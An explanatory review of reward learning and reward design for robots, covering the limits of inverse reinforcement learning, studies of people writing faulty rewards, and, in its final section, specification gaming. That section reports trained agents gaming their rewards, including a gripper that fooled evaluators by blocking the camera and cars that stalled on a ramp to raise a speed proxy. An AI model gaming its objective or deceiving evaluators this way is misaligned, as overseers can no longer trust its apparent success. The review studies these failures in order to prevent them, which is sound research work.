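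There are ways around it, some of which robot builders already use. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy outputs several actions at once and the robot carries them all out before looking again. Another is a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random numbers and refines them into an action, so its outputs can vary in more complicated ways than a smooth formula allows. On the constructed task, a diffusion policy drifted less than ordinary cloning, and chunking reduced the drift further. Sending no commands did better than every learned policy, which shows how unusual the task is. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary cloning works if the expert keeps the system stable and the recordings are spread widely enough around the intended path. But if disturbances grow by themselves, as they do for a robot balancing on one leg, the worst-case error still grows exponentially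 for any method that learns from recordings alone.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Cloning copies what a person did in the situations they faced. The main reason to infer a reward instead is that it could, in principle, guide a robot in situations the person never faced. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the rewards under which a given policy is best, and found that there are very many.

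Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition for rewards that depend only on the current state. The reward for being in a state is the same whichever action the person takes there, so it cannot explain the choice of action. Only the prospects in the next state matter. If V(s′) is the return that the person's policy earns from state s′ onwards, the policy π is optimal when, for every state s and every alternative action a,

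$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V(s')$$

A reward of zero everywhere makes V zero everywhere, and the condition reduces to 0 ≥ 0. Zero reward is therefore consistent with every behaviour, because no behaviour earns more than any other. The same is true of any constant reward. The condition is also linear in the reward, so if two rewards satisfy it, their sum does too.

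Ng and Russell added a preference for the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they also penalised large rewards in a way that favours solutions with rewards in only a few states. Both preferences are sensible tie-breakers, but the demonstrations don't support them. Maximum margin planning, a later method, similarly looks for costs that give the demonstrated path a lower total cost than every alternative by a clear margin. It has difficulty when people demonstrate imperfectly and no reward makes their behaviour the best.

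### Maximum-entropy inference

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated imperfect choices as information. They describe each path ζ by a list of features f_ζ, such as its length and the metres of mud on it, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these with weights θ. The method looks for a probability distribution over paths whose average features match those of the demonstrations. Many distributions do, so it takes the one with the highest entropy, which favours no path beyond what the match requires. When actions have certain outcomes, the distribution is:

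$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^{\top} f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

Z(θ) is the sum of the top line over all paths, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Equally good paths are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. To find the weights, the algorithm maximises L, the log-probability of the demonstrations, by following its gradient:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

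The first term, f̃, is the average of the features over the demonstrations, and the second is the average the model currently predicts. Each update raises a feature's weight if its average in the demonstrations is higher than the model predicts, and training stops when the averages match.

Take a driver who can reach a hut by a 100 m route with 20 m of mud or a dry route of 140 m, and who takes the muddy one 80% of the time. A reward of zero no longer fits, because it predicts an even split. Odds of 4 to 1 mean that the costs of the routes must differ by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. With c_d for the cost of a metre of distance and c_m for the extra cost of a metre of mud, the only requirement is:

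$$40\,c_d - 20\,c_m = 1.386$$

That is one equation with two unknowns, so its solutions form a line. They all give the same result for this road, but their results differ after a storm leaves 60 m of mud on the short route.

| Cost per metre of distance | Extra cost per metre of mud | Chance of short route, 20 m of mud | Chance of short route, 60 m of mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.0507 | 80% | 34% |
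| 0.0347 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.0277 | −0.0139 | 80% | 87% |
| 0 | −0.0693 | 80% | 98% |

The driver dislikes mud in the top row, is indifferent to it in the second and likes it in the last two. Gradient training that starts with both costs at zero ends at the third row. With zero costs, the model predicts an even split, with an average trip of 120 m and 10 m of mud. The recorded trips average 108 m and 16 m, so they are shorter and muddier than predicted. Each update therefore makes distance more costly and mud more attractive, until the averages match. The driver's apparent taste for mud comes entirely from the starting point. Recording another thousand trips on the same road would pin down the 80% more precisely, but the same line of solutions would still fit.

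None of this matters for predicting or copying the driver on the original road, because every row gives the same average distance and the same average amount of mud. If the driver's true cost is a weighted sum of the two, the model does exactly as well as the driver, whatever the weights are. Ziebart and colleagues rely on this guarantee.

They tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, using 22 features of roads and turns. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the predicted route shared an average of 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 75% for maximum margin planning and 72% for a model that always chose the fastest route. The guarantee would lead one to expect good prediction in the same city, so this result is only weak evidence that the learned costs reflect the drivers' real reasons.

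### What unlimited data would leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out exactly what remains undetermined about a demonstrator's goal after infinitely many demonstrations. One case is a *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator, who takes better actions with exponentially higher probability. If the algorithm is given how sharply this demonstrator favours better actions, two ambiguities remain.

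The first is potential-based shaping. It does not change how much better one action is than another, so no one can tell from demonstrations whether the objective includes it.

The second ambiguity arises when an action has uncertain results. Suppose that carrying a glass quickly across a laboratory breaks it 10% of the time. One reward gives 1 for an intact glass and −5 for a broken one, and another gives 0 for an intact glass and 4 for a broken one. Both average 0.4. If the reward can be set separately for each action and result, we cannot tell the two apart from recordings made in the laboratory. In a kitchen with a slippery floor, where fast carrying breaks half the glasses, the average is −2 under the first reward and 2 under the second.

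Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If an action has different effects in the new environment than in the training environment, the recordings may place no limit on the reward a robot expects for that action in the new one. Simulators never match the physical world exactly, so a reward learned in simulation can have this problem. Both ambiguities are harmless if the environment stays the same, because all the remaining rewards have the same best policies.

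A demonstrator who always acts optimally reveals even less about the reward. Their demonstrations show which actions are best but not by how much, so they rule out fewer possible reward functions than a Boltzmann-rational person's occasional mistakes would.

### Goals and mistakes

All these methods assume some link between what people want and what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an algorithm could also learn that link from behaviour. They describe a person as a reward R plus a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy p(R).

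Any reward then fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The driver may want to save time and be good at choosing routes, want to waste time and be systematically bad at doing so, or want nothing and follow a fixed habit. Because so many rewards remain possible, any policy a robot adopts will have a loss half as large as the worst possible under at least one of those rewards.

When many explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help identify a person's goals. Reversing the signs of both the reward (what the person wants) and the planner (how they act on it) produces the same behaviour and takes only a few extra symbols to describe. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one. For example, an explanation that assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does, with a planner that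 picks the largest immediate reward, needs no account of human biases. The argument is partly informal because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and the paper has to assume a reasonable one.

Observing people in more varied situations does not solve the problem either, because a person who is consistently wrong on one road can be consistently wrong on all of them. Solving it requires assumptions about people that behaviour alone cannot confirm. If an operator has been asked to lift a cube, for example, few would dispute the assumption that they are trying to lift it. The problem is more serious when a robot has to infer what people want from ordinary life, where it is often unclear whether they chose to do something or did it without deciding to.

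### A wrong model of the demonstrator

In practice, an algorithm starts with a fixed model of the demonstrator, and that model is always somewhat wrong. If an operator pauses above the cube in every recording because the video lags, an algorithm that treats all errors as random will assign value to hovering.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors in the model of the demonstrator leave the best policy unchanged. If the algorithm assumes a perfect demonstrator, any deviation from that assumption can lead it to a reward with the wrong best policy. An algorithm that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator tolerates much more error, and still finds a reward with the right best policies if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. The lagging operator does not meet this condition, because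 pausing is their most frequent choice in that state. For the algorithm to rank *all* policies correctly, the Boltzmann-rational model can be wrong only about how consistently the person favours better actions.

None of the standard models can guarantee that the learned reward leads to the best policy if the algorithm assumes the wrong discount factor or is wrong about how the environment responds to actions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can make the learned reward almost unrelated to the true one, though they had suspected that a small error would have only a small effect. The distance between the two rewards can be about 0.5 on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank policies identically, to 1.

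Shaping explains how. Suppose the algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.99, while the person's is 0.98. The algorithm may return a reward that includes shaping from any potential Φ, since by its own assumption such a term changes nothing. With the person's discount factor, the term no longer cancels, and it leaves an extra reward of

$$(0.99 - 0.98)\,\Phi(s')$$

for entering state s′. If Φ is 1,000 for some useless position of the arm, going there earns an extra 10, which is more than enough to outweigh a true reward of at most 1 per step. An algorithm that prefers small rewards would probably not return a potential of 1,000. The theorem shows that the recordings do not rule it out, so any protection has to come from the algorithm's other preferences.

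### Accurate rewards and bad policies

Checking a learned reward against known values may not catch these faults, because a reward with a small average error can still rank policies wrongly. Skalse and Abate point out that multiplying a reward by a tiny number and by minus that number gives two almost equal rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders.

Rescaling the rewards before comparing them removes that example, but another problem remains. Suppose a learned reward for cube lifting is exactly right in every state in the recordings, so its measured error on them is zero. In one state outside the recordings, with the hand hovering past the edge of the table, it gives 2 per step instead of 0. If holding the cube up earns 1 per step, a policy trained on the learned reward will move the hand past the edge and keep it there. A cloned policy ends up in unfamiliar states by accident, whereas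 reinforcement learning searches for states with high rewards, including those where the reward is wrong.

Errors of this kind appear once the robot has a policy to run, so checking the learned reward in the states the policy visits is more informative than testing it on more of the demonstrator's recordings.

### Narrowing the possibilities

Much of the ambiguity about rewards comes from watching people in only one setting. If the driver's choices are also recorded after the storm, and they take the short route 34% of the time, there is a second equation:

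$$40\,c_d - 60\,c_m = -0.642$$

The two together have exactly one solution, a cost of 0.06 for distance and 0.0507 for mud. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Amin and Singh showed something similar in general. Observing a person who acts optimally in a sufficiently rich range of environments determines the reward except for its scale and an added constant, neither of which affects which actions are best. The environments must cover every way the environment could respond to actions, which nobody can arrange for a real robot. In the driver example, one more road was enough because the model had only two unknown costs.

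Limiting the form of the reward can therefore replace much of the data. In the glass example, suppose a broken glass must count the same however it breaks, and careful carrying breaks only 1% of glasses. Careful carrying then averages 0.94 under the first reward and 0.04 under the second. A person with the first reward would usually carry the glass carefully, and a person with the second would usually hurry, so even the laboratory recordings are now enough to distinguish the two rewards. Skalse and Abate likewise note that their negative results may not hold when the algorithm considers only a restricted set of rewards. However, that set has to include the true reward, and choosing the set is itself part of designing the reward. If an engineer leaves mud off the list of features, the algorithm cannot learn that the driver minds it, however many roads the demonstrations cover.

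Another option is to ask people which of two short stretches of behaviour they prefer. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons determine the reward for everything that can physically happen. The proof assumes that people make errors in one precise pattern, more often when the two stretches are close in value, so the frequency of errors shows how much better one stretch is than the other. Comparisons can include behaviour that no demonstrator would show, such as dropping a glass, but interpreting the answers still requires a model of the person who gives them.

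## Studies of people writing reward functions

Theory explains how a written reward can go wrong, but not how often people write bad ones or why. Researchers have studied both questions by watching people write rewards and by checking rewards in published papers.

### Tuning a reward to one learner

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained a policy on it, looked at the behaviour and revised the reward until they were satisfied. Language models can now run the same loop, as in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*.

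Each revision responds to how one algorithm behaved with one group of settings, so the finished reward may suit only that algorithm. Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfitted* if it beats some alternative in the set-up where the designer tuned it but loses to that alternative across the wider range of set-ups in which people might use it.

They looked for overfitting in a version of the grid that Singh and colleagues used, where a learner can eat only when it is not thirsty. An episode lasts 200 steps, the learner has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and the task metric is the number of steps without hunger. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. After discarding reward functions that obviously encouraged the wrong behaviour, the team had 5,196 left. They trained ten learners on each, ranked the reward functions by the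 number of hunger-free steps during training, and repeated the process with different settings.

The rankings were barely correlated. The team compared them with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way, 0 when they agree on half the pairs and −1 when they agree on none. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, meaning the rankings agreed on about 54% of pairs. Changing the learning rate, which sets how much each experience changes the learner's estimates, gave a tau of 0.11. In a smaller test with 107 rewards and four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

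Some of this disagreement between rankings is probably noise, since ten learners are too few to separate similar rewards. But large gaps for particular rewards persisted over 1,000 further runs. One reward produced about 94,000 hunger-free steps with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99, out of a possible 400,000. Some disagreement is expected when the discount factor changes, because that also changes the objective. But the rankings also disagreed across learning rates, which don't affect the objective.

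The scores cover all of training, so a reward that leads to the right policy slowly ranks below one that leads to it quickly. The experiment therefore measures how well rewards speed up learning more than how well they describe the task. This is a problem for comparing algorithms. If a team tunes a reward with its own method and then tests a rival method on the same reward, the rival may lose only because the reward wasn't tuned for it.

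### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to solve the same task. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each participant chose the four numbers, an algorithm and its settings, trained at least three learners, and submitted the combination they thought best. They talked through their reasoning as they worked. Participants with the ten best submissions received a bonus.

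The researchers judged each reward by computing its best policy directly and comparing that policy's hunger-free steps with the most possible. This distinguishes a wrong objective from a failure of training. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. In the second case, 53% of the experts had therefore submitted a reward that failed to encode the task.

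The experts' testing was partly to blame. The software put food and water in random corners for each training run, and they landed in opposite corners only a third of the time, so an expert who tested their final reward with a single training run would probably have seen an easy layout.

All but one participant added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone. Overfitting also looked common. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that produced about 138,000 hunger-free steps with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one whose values were up to 150 times larger, which produced about 1,000.

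However, the 15 out of 22 figure depends on a lenient test. "Clearly better" meant 20,000 extra hunger-free steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per 200-step episode. The researchers also replaced each participant's own algorithm and settings with standard ones, so a reward that suited the participant's choices could still count as overfitted. The 53% figure is more reliable because it involves no training.

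### How a sensible ranking becomes a bad reward

Most of the experts (83%) chose their numbers by asking how good each situation was. Participant 25 gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, and −1 to being both, which they considered worst. They thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, so they gave 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty.

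The trouble is that a learner adds these numbers up over time. Suppose the food is *d* steps from the water. The learner drinks, walks to the food while hungry (0.3 a step), eats for about 10 steps until it becomes thirsty (1 a step), and walks back hungry and thirsty (−1 a step). Its average reward per step is roughly

$$\frac{0.3d + 10 - d}{10 + 2d} = \frac{10 - 0.7d}{10 + 2d}$$

If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it is hungry but not thirsty and earns roughly 0.3 a step.

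| Steps from water to food | Average reward for eating | Average reward for staying at the water | Share of steps without hunger when eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.3 | 36% |

In this participant's small grid, the distance is 3 steps in the best layout and 9 in the worst. In the worst layout, the best policy under the participant's reward is to drink forever and never eat, which scores zero on the task.

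The formula ignores thirst that arises on the way to the food. That happens on about 61% of 9-step trips, which makes eating even less attractive. It happens on about 27% of 3-step trips, where eating still yields more reward than staying.

Only 30% of the experts mentioned how rewards accumulate, and at least one of them still chose a faulty reward. Participant 23 warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the learner would stay at the water to collect it instead of looking for food, but then submitted a reward of 0.5 for exactly that situation. It failed in layouts with food and water in opposite corners.

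With 30 people, the true failure rate among similar experts could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. Even that range doesn't carry over to robotics. A robot's reward usually has more terms, which should make errors more likely, but its designers have weeks instead of an hour, and colleagues who can check their work. The study shows that trained people make this mistake even in a task small enough to check by hand, so the complexity of real robots can't be the only cause.

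### Rewards in published driving research

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) studied rewards that researchers had considered good enough to publish. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 of them in detail, often writing to the researchers for missing information. They devised eight sanity checks. A reward that fails any of the first four in the table below has a fault, and failing any of the others is a warning.

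| Question to ask of a reward | Result or example from driving |
|---|---|
| Does it reward a way of driving instead of an outcome? | 13 of 19 papers clearly did this |
| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| How much risk of a crash does it accept? | All 9 accepted more than drunk teenage drivers pose |
| Do trained policies exploit a loophole? | One racing car clung to the centre of the track |
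| Does it leave out something people care about? | A reward for progress alone may produce jerky rides |
| Does it count anything twice? | Penalties for collisions and for repairs both count damage to the car |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process had |
| Does the paper fully describe the problem? | 1 of 10 did |

The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. People would choose the parked car. But Knox shows in a lecture that if a reward gives 1 point for each stretch of road and subtracts 1 for a crash, a car that drives four stretches and then crashes earns 3 points, while the parked car earns 0.

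The third check finds the success rate *p* at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

In the earlier example, a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. The two sides are equal when *p* is 5/6, so this reward favours driving unless more than one trip in six ends in a crash. On a 10 km route where crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 km. A designer who wanted the car to stay parked unless it could average 100,000 km between crashes would need a crash penalty of about 100,000. Even the strictest of the nine published rewards favoured driving at up to about 2,000 times the crash rate per kilometre that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

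Setting a huge penalty for crashing may not work. Knox points out that some learning algorithms clip rewards to a fixed range, which would shrink a penalty of a million to the same size as the reward for arriving. Discounting also shrinks penalties that come later. With ten decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for a crash one minute away counts for only about 0.2% of its written value.

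These results may be less serious in practice than they sound. A reward function that ranks crashing above staying parked usually ranks a safe arrival above both, so the best policy may still be safe if careful driving can always avoid a crash. The faulty ranking matters when some risk remains and the car has to choose between taking it and slowing down, waiting or not setting off. Such choices are common on real roads but may be rarer in simulation. The audit covered research, much of it in simulation and including one paper about a racing game, so it is not direct evidence about the software in cars on the road.

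Small penalties also have a practical justification. Early in training, a car penalised heavily for every crash may learn to avoid crashes by never moving. Knox and colleagues accept the problem but think designers can solve it without keeping the penalty small, by starting from a competent policy or by raising the penalty to its full value as the driving improves.

The shaping in these papers, which included penalties for changing lanes and rewards for steering straight, is harder to defend. Staying in lane and steering straight are reasonable most of the time, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from someone driving erratically. None of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping explicitly separated it from the true objective, so a reader could not tell which terms described good driving and which were there to speed up training.

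### Goals and rewards written by non-experts

People might do better if they could list what should be true at the end instead of assigning numbers. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested this with 30 people recruited online, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. Half of them watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a set of blocks being stacked and a self-driving car collecting a passenger, then tried to specify each behaviour both as a goal and as a reward. A goal was a list of facts to achieve. A reward was a table of points for taking a certain action while a certain fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot holds the suitcase.

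Only 8 of 45 goals were correct, compared with 21 of 45 rewards, although the researchers had expected goals to be easier to get right. Four of the 21 correct rewards also allowed other behaviour to score equally well, so only 17 were correct by a stricter standard.

Most of the wrong goals included things that had been true along the way but were no longer true at the end, such as the robot holding a suitcase it had since put down. When a new version of the videos showed facts becoming false, 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards were correct. In another variant, which attached points only to facts, each method produced 10 correct answers out of 15. The large advantage for rewards in the first experiment was therefore probably due more to the instructions than to rewards themselves.

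The other half of the participants predicted behaviour from a finished specification by choosing among three videos. They were right 42 times out of 45 with goals and 41 with rewards. Choosing among three videos is much easier than predicting behaviour from a reward with no options given, so this is weak evidence that people can read rewards in general.

Goals were easier to write than rewards, though people weren't more accurate with them. Participants took an average of 82 seconds to write a goal and 149 to write a reward. They rated rewards as more demanding, and 87% found goals easier to specify.

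Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and their tasks leave out the main danger found in the grid study. Every action had a predictable result, and the robot could not get stuck in a loop collecting points. Participant 25's reward fails because it gives points repeatedly for staying at the water. Without such loops, the study can show that ordinary people can assign points to a short, predictable task, but not that they would avoid this kind of mistake. The samples are also too small for similar scores to show that the two methods are equally good.

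### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

Trial and error finds faults by training a policy, which is slow and ties the result to one algorithm. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed checking the reward directly. A person ranks some examples of behaviour, the reward ranks the same examples by their returns, and the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how well the rankings agree. It is a version of Kendall's tau:

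$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings, and Q is the number ordered in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

The driving reward, which gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for a parked car and −50 for a crash, illustrates the calculation. Adding a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash makes four options, which form six pairs. The reward ranks five pairs as most people do, but it ranks the gamble above the parked car, and most people do the opposite. With no ties, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

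Potential-based shaping does not affect the score in tasks without a time limit, provided that the examples in each pair start from the same conditions. But the score weights all disagreements equally. The single mistake in the driving example is about whether to risk a crash, yet a reward with three harmless mistakes would score lower. The score also covers only the examples someone has ranked, and a policy may later find behaviour that nobody thought to include.

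The team tested whether the score helps by asking 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the hungry-thirsty grid. All of them could see how a supposed expert had ranked 12 recordings. Participants picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time without the score, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the disagreements. The test favoured the score because the "expert" ranking came from the task metric itself. A real expert would be less consistent and would need time to produce the ranking.

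*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic task. Another 11 practitioners set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander, guided by a person's choices between 15 pairs of video clips. Six saw the alignment score after every change and five did not. Policies trained on the final rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time for the group that saw the score and 20% for the group that did not.

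The difference is statistically significant but depends heavily on individual participants. The 20% average has a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five people in the group, this means that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's almost never did. If one more person had succeeded, the group's average would have doubled. The score also saved participants little work. Those who had it changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those without it.

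### Reading, testing and correcting a written reward

These studies contain a good deal of evidence that people write rewards badly, but they also show the main advantage of a written reward, which is that people can inspect and correct it directly. Anyone can find the fault in participant 25's reward with a few lines of arithmetic. Replacing that reward with the task metric, which gives 1 for a step without hunger and 0 otherwise, fixes the fault because staying at the water then earns nothing. This doesn't require recording new demonstrations or guessing what a network has learned.

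Some rewards are much easier to check than others, and Knox recommends choosing one whose total measures something meaningful. If a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, its return is minus the number of steps it took. If it gets 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise, its expected return is its probability of winning. A reward of 1 for every move towards the goal has no such meaningful total, and a robot can collect more of it by going in circles, as the simulated bicycle did.

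Knox also recommends first writing the objective without shaping, then keeping any shaping in a separate function. The designer can then plot the true and shaped returns during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the true return falls, the shaping is making the policy worse at the task.

Weights are harder to set because the terms often have different units. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money where possible. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose asking people instead. Their method begins by asking why each objective matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". It then picks measurable terms and finds their weights by asking someone to choose between invented outcomes. Each question is designed to rule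 out about half of the remaining possibilities. The number of questions needed has a mathematical upper limit, but the method assumes that the answers never contradict one another, and Shi and Knox have not tested it on users.

Language models cannot yet reliably turn a description of an objective into a reward function. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested this approach on pandemic rules, insulin doses and highway driving, and judged the results with the alignment coefficient. Even when the model was given a very detailed description of the true reward, the reward it wrote was often no better aligned than one written without the description. Rewards were better aligned when the model proposed the terms and the weights were set using answers to comparison questions.

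Even a readable reward needs testing in more than one environment, as the opposite-corner layouts showed. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a tool that looks for environments where the current reward leads to bad behaviour, so the designer can revise it before the robot is deployed. Fourteen robotics experts tried the tool, designing driving rewards over four rounds. Other researchers go further and treat the written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants.

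People can also read a reward formula without being able to predict what it will do. In the 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues, practitioners could see both reward functions, but without the alignment score more than half of them chose no better than chance. One said it was "very hard to just look at the reward function" and guess the result. Calculating returns for specific behaviours and comparing them with a person's preferences helped.

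The same calculation works on a learned reward, and Knox and colleagues recommend it there too, because designers otherwise have little to check a learned reward against. If a short written formula fails the test, the designer can usually see which term caused the wrong ranking and change it. Fixing a reward stored in a neural network usually means adding data, retraining, and then checking what else has changed.

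## Simulated robots that exploit their rewards

Some faults in a reward appear only after a robot has trained on it. Researchers find most of them in simulation, where a robot can try millions of movements without breaking anything. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome.

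### A flipped brick and a faked grasp

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, so the team added smaller rewards for reaching the brick and lifting it. While they were designing these rewards, the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of picking it up. The lifting reward depended on the position of one point on the brick, and the team had chosen the wrong one. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward was based on the height of the brick's underside, which ends up on top when the brick is flipped.

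The team found two other faults. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way unsuitable for stacking. In the other, it held the brick and never stacked it, because it would lose the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. The second fault may not have been an error in the objective. With the values the team published, a stacked brick earns 1 per step and a held brick at most 0.5, so an arm that stacked the brick would soon make up for the brief loss of reward. If the values were similar when the fault appeared, stacking was already the best policy and training had failed to find it.

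The finished policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. The arm also learned the whole task from the stacking reward alone when attempts began partway through successful runs by an already trained controller.

A learned reward can go wrong too. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people watch pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and choose the better one. A network r̂ learned to predict the choices, on the assumption that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

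$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})}}{e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})} + e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 2})}}$$

If the predicted rewards in one clip add up to 1 more than in the other, people should choose that clip about 73% of the time. A policy trains on the predicted reward, r̂, while people keep comparing new clips of its behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a reward for the same trick and got a less elegant flip.

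The same post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. This fooled the evaluators, so even a reward that predicted their choices perfectly would have favored the same behavior. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

The reward can also fail when the evaluators see everything they need. In one test on the video game Pong, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. The early clips contained too little skilled play to show what the reward was missing, so the team recommends collecting feedback throughout training.

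Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 cases of gaming by 2020, including a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. The collection shows that robots can game written and learned rewards in many ways. It can't show how often they do, because the cases came from existing lists and researchers' submissions, and nobody counted the training runs behind them. People are also more likely to report a surprising failure than a reward that worked or a robot that fell over. To estimate a rate, someone would have to choose a set of rewards before knowing how the robots would behave.

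### More capable learners can do worse

Krakovna and colleagues argue that accurate objectives become more important as learning algorithms improve, because a good algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this in four simulated settings: driving automated cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. None of them involves a robot arm or a walking robot.

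The team wrote nine faulty proxy rewards, trained policies on them and measured how well each policy scored under the true reward. They mainly varied the size of the policy's network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the setting. They also varied training length, action precision and observation quality.

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly at a certain level of capability. In one of the four, automated cars joined a highway full of human drivers. The true reward was higher for short journeys, but the proxy was based on average speed, with faster being better. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger ones stopped the automated cars on the ramp.

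A proxy reward based on average speed can favour leaving one car on the ramp forever. Suppose 19 cars drive at 30 metres per second while one waits on the ramp. The average speed of all 20 is 28.5. If the waiting car merges and all 20 slow to 27, the average falls to 27.

Some kinds of mistake did more harm than others.

| Mistake in the proxy | Example | Proxies for which the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
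| Right terms, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| A term missing or replaced by another | Average speed instead of journey time | 3 of 4 |
| Measurement in only part of the environment | Speed measured only near the merge | 1 of 1 |

Nine proxies are too few to establish a general pattern, but a reward with a wrong weight still gives the robot some incentive to do each thing the designer cares about.

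The other measures of capability gave similar results. When the automated cars could control their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the team did not count this proxy among the five harmful ones. But with another Riverraid proxy, which rewarded surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better and usually earned more true reward.

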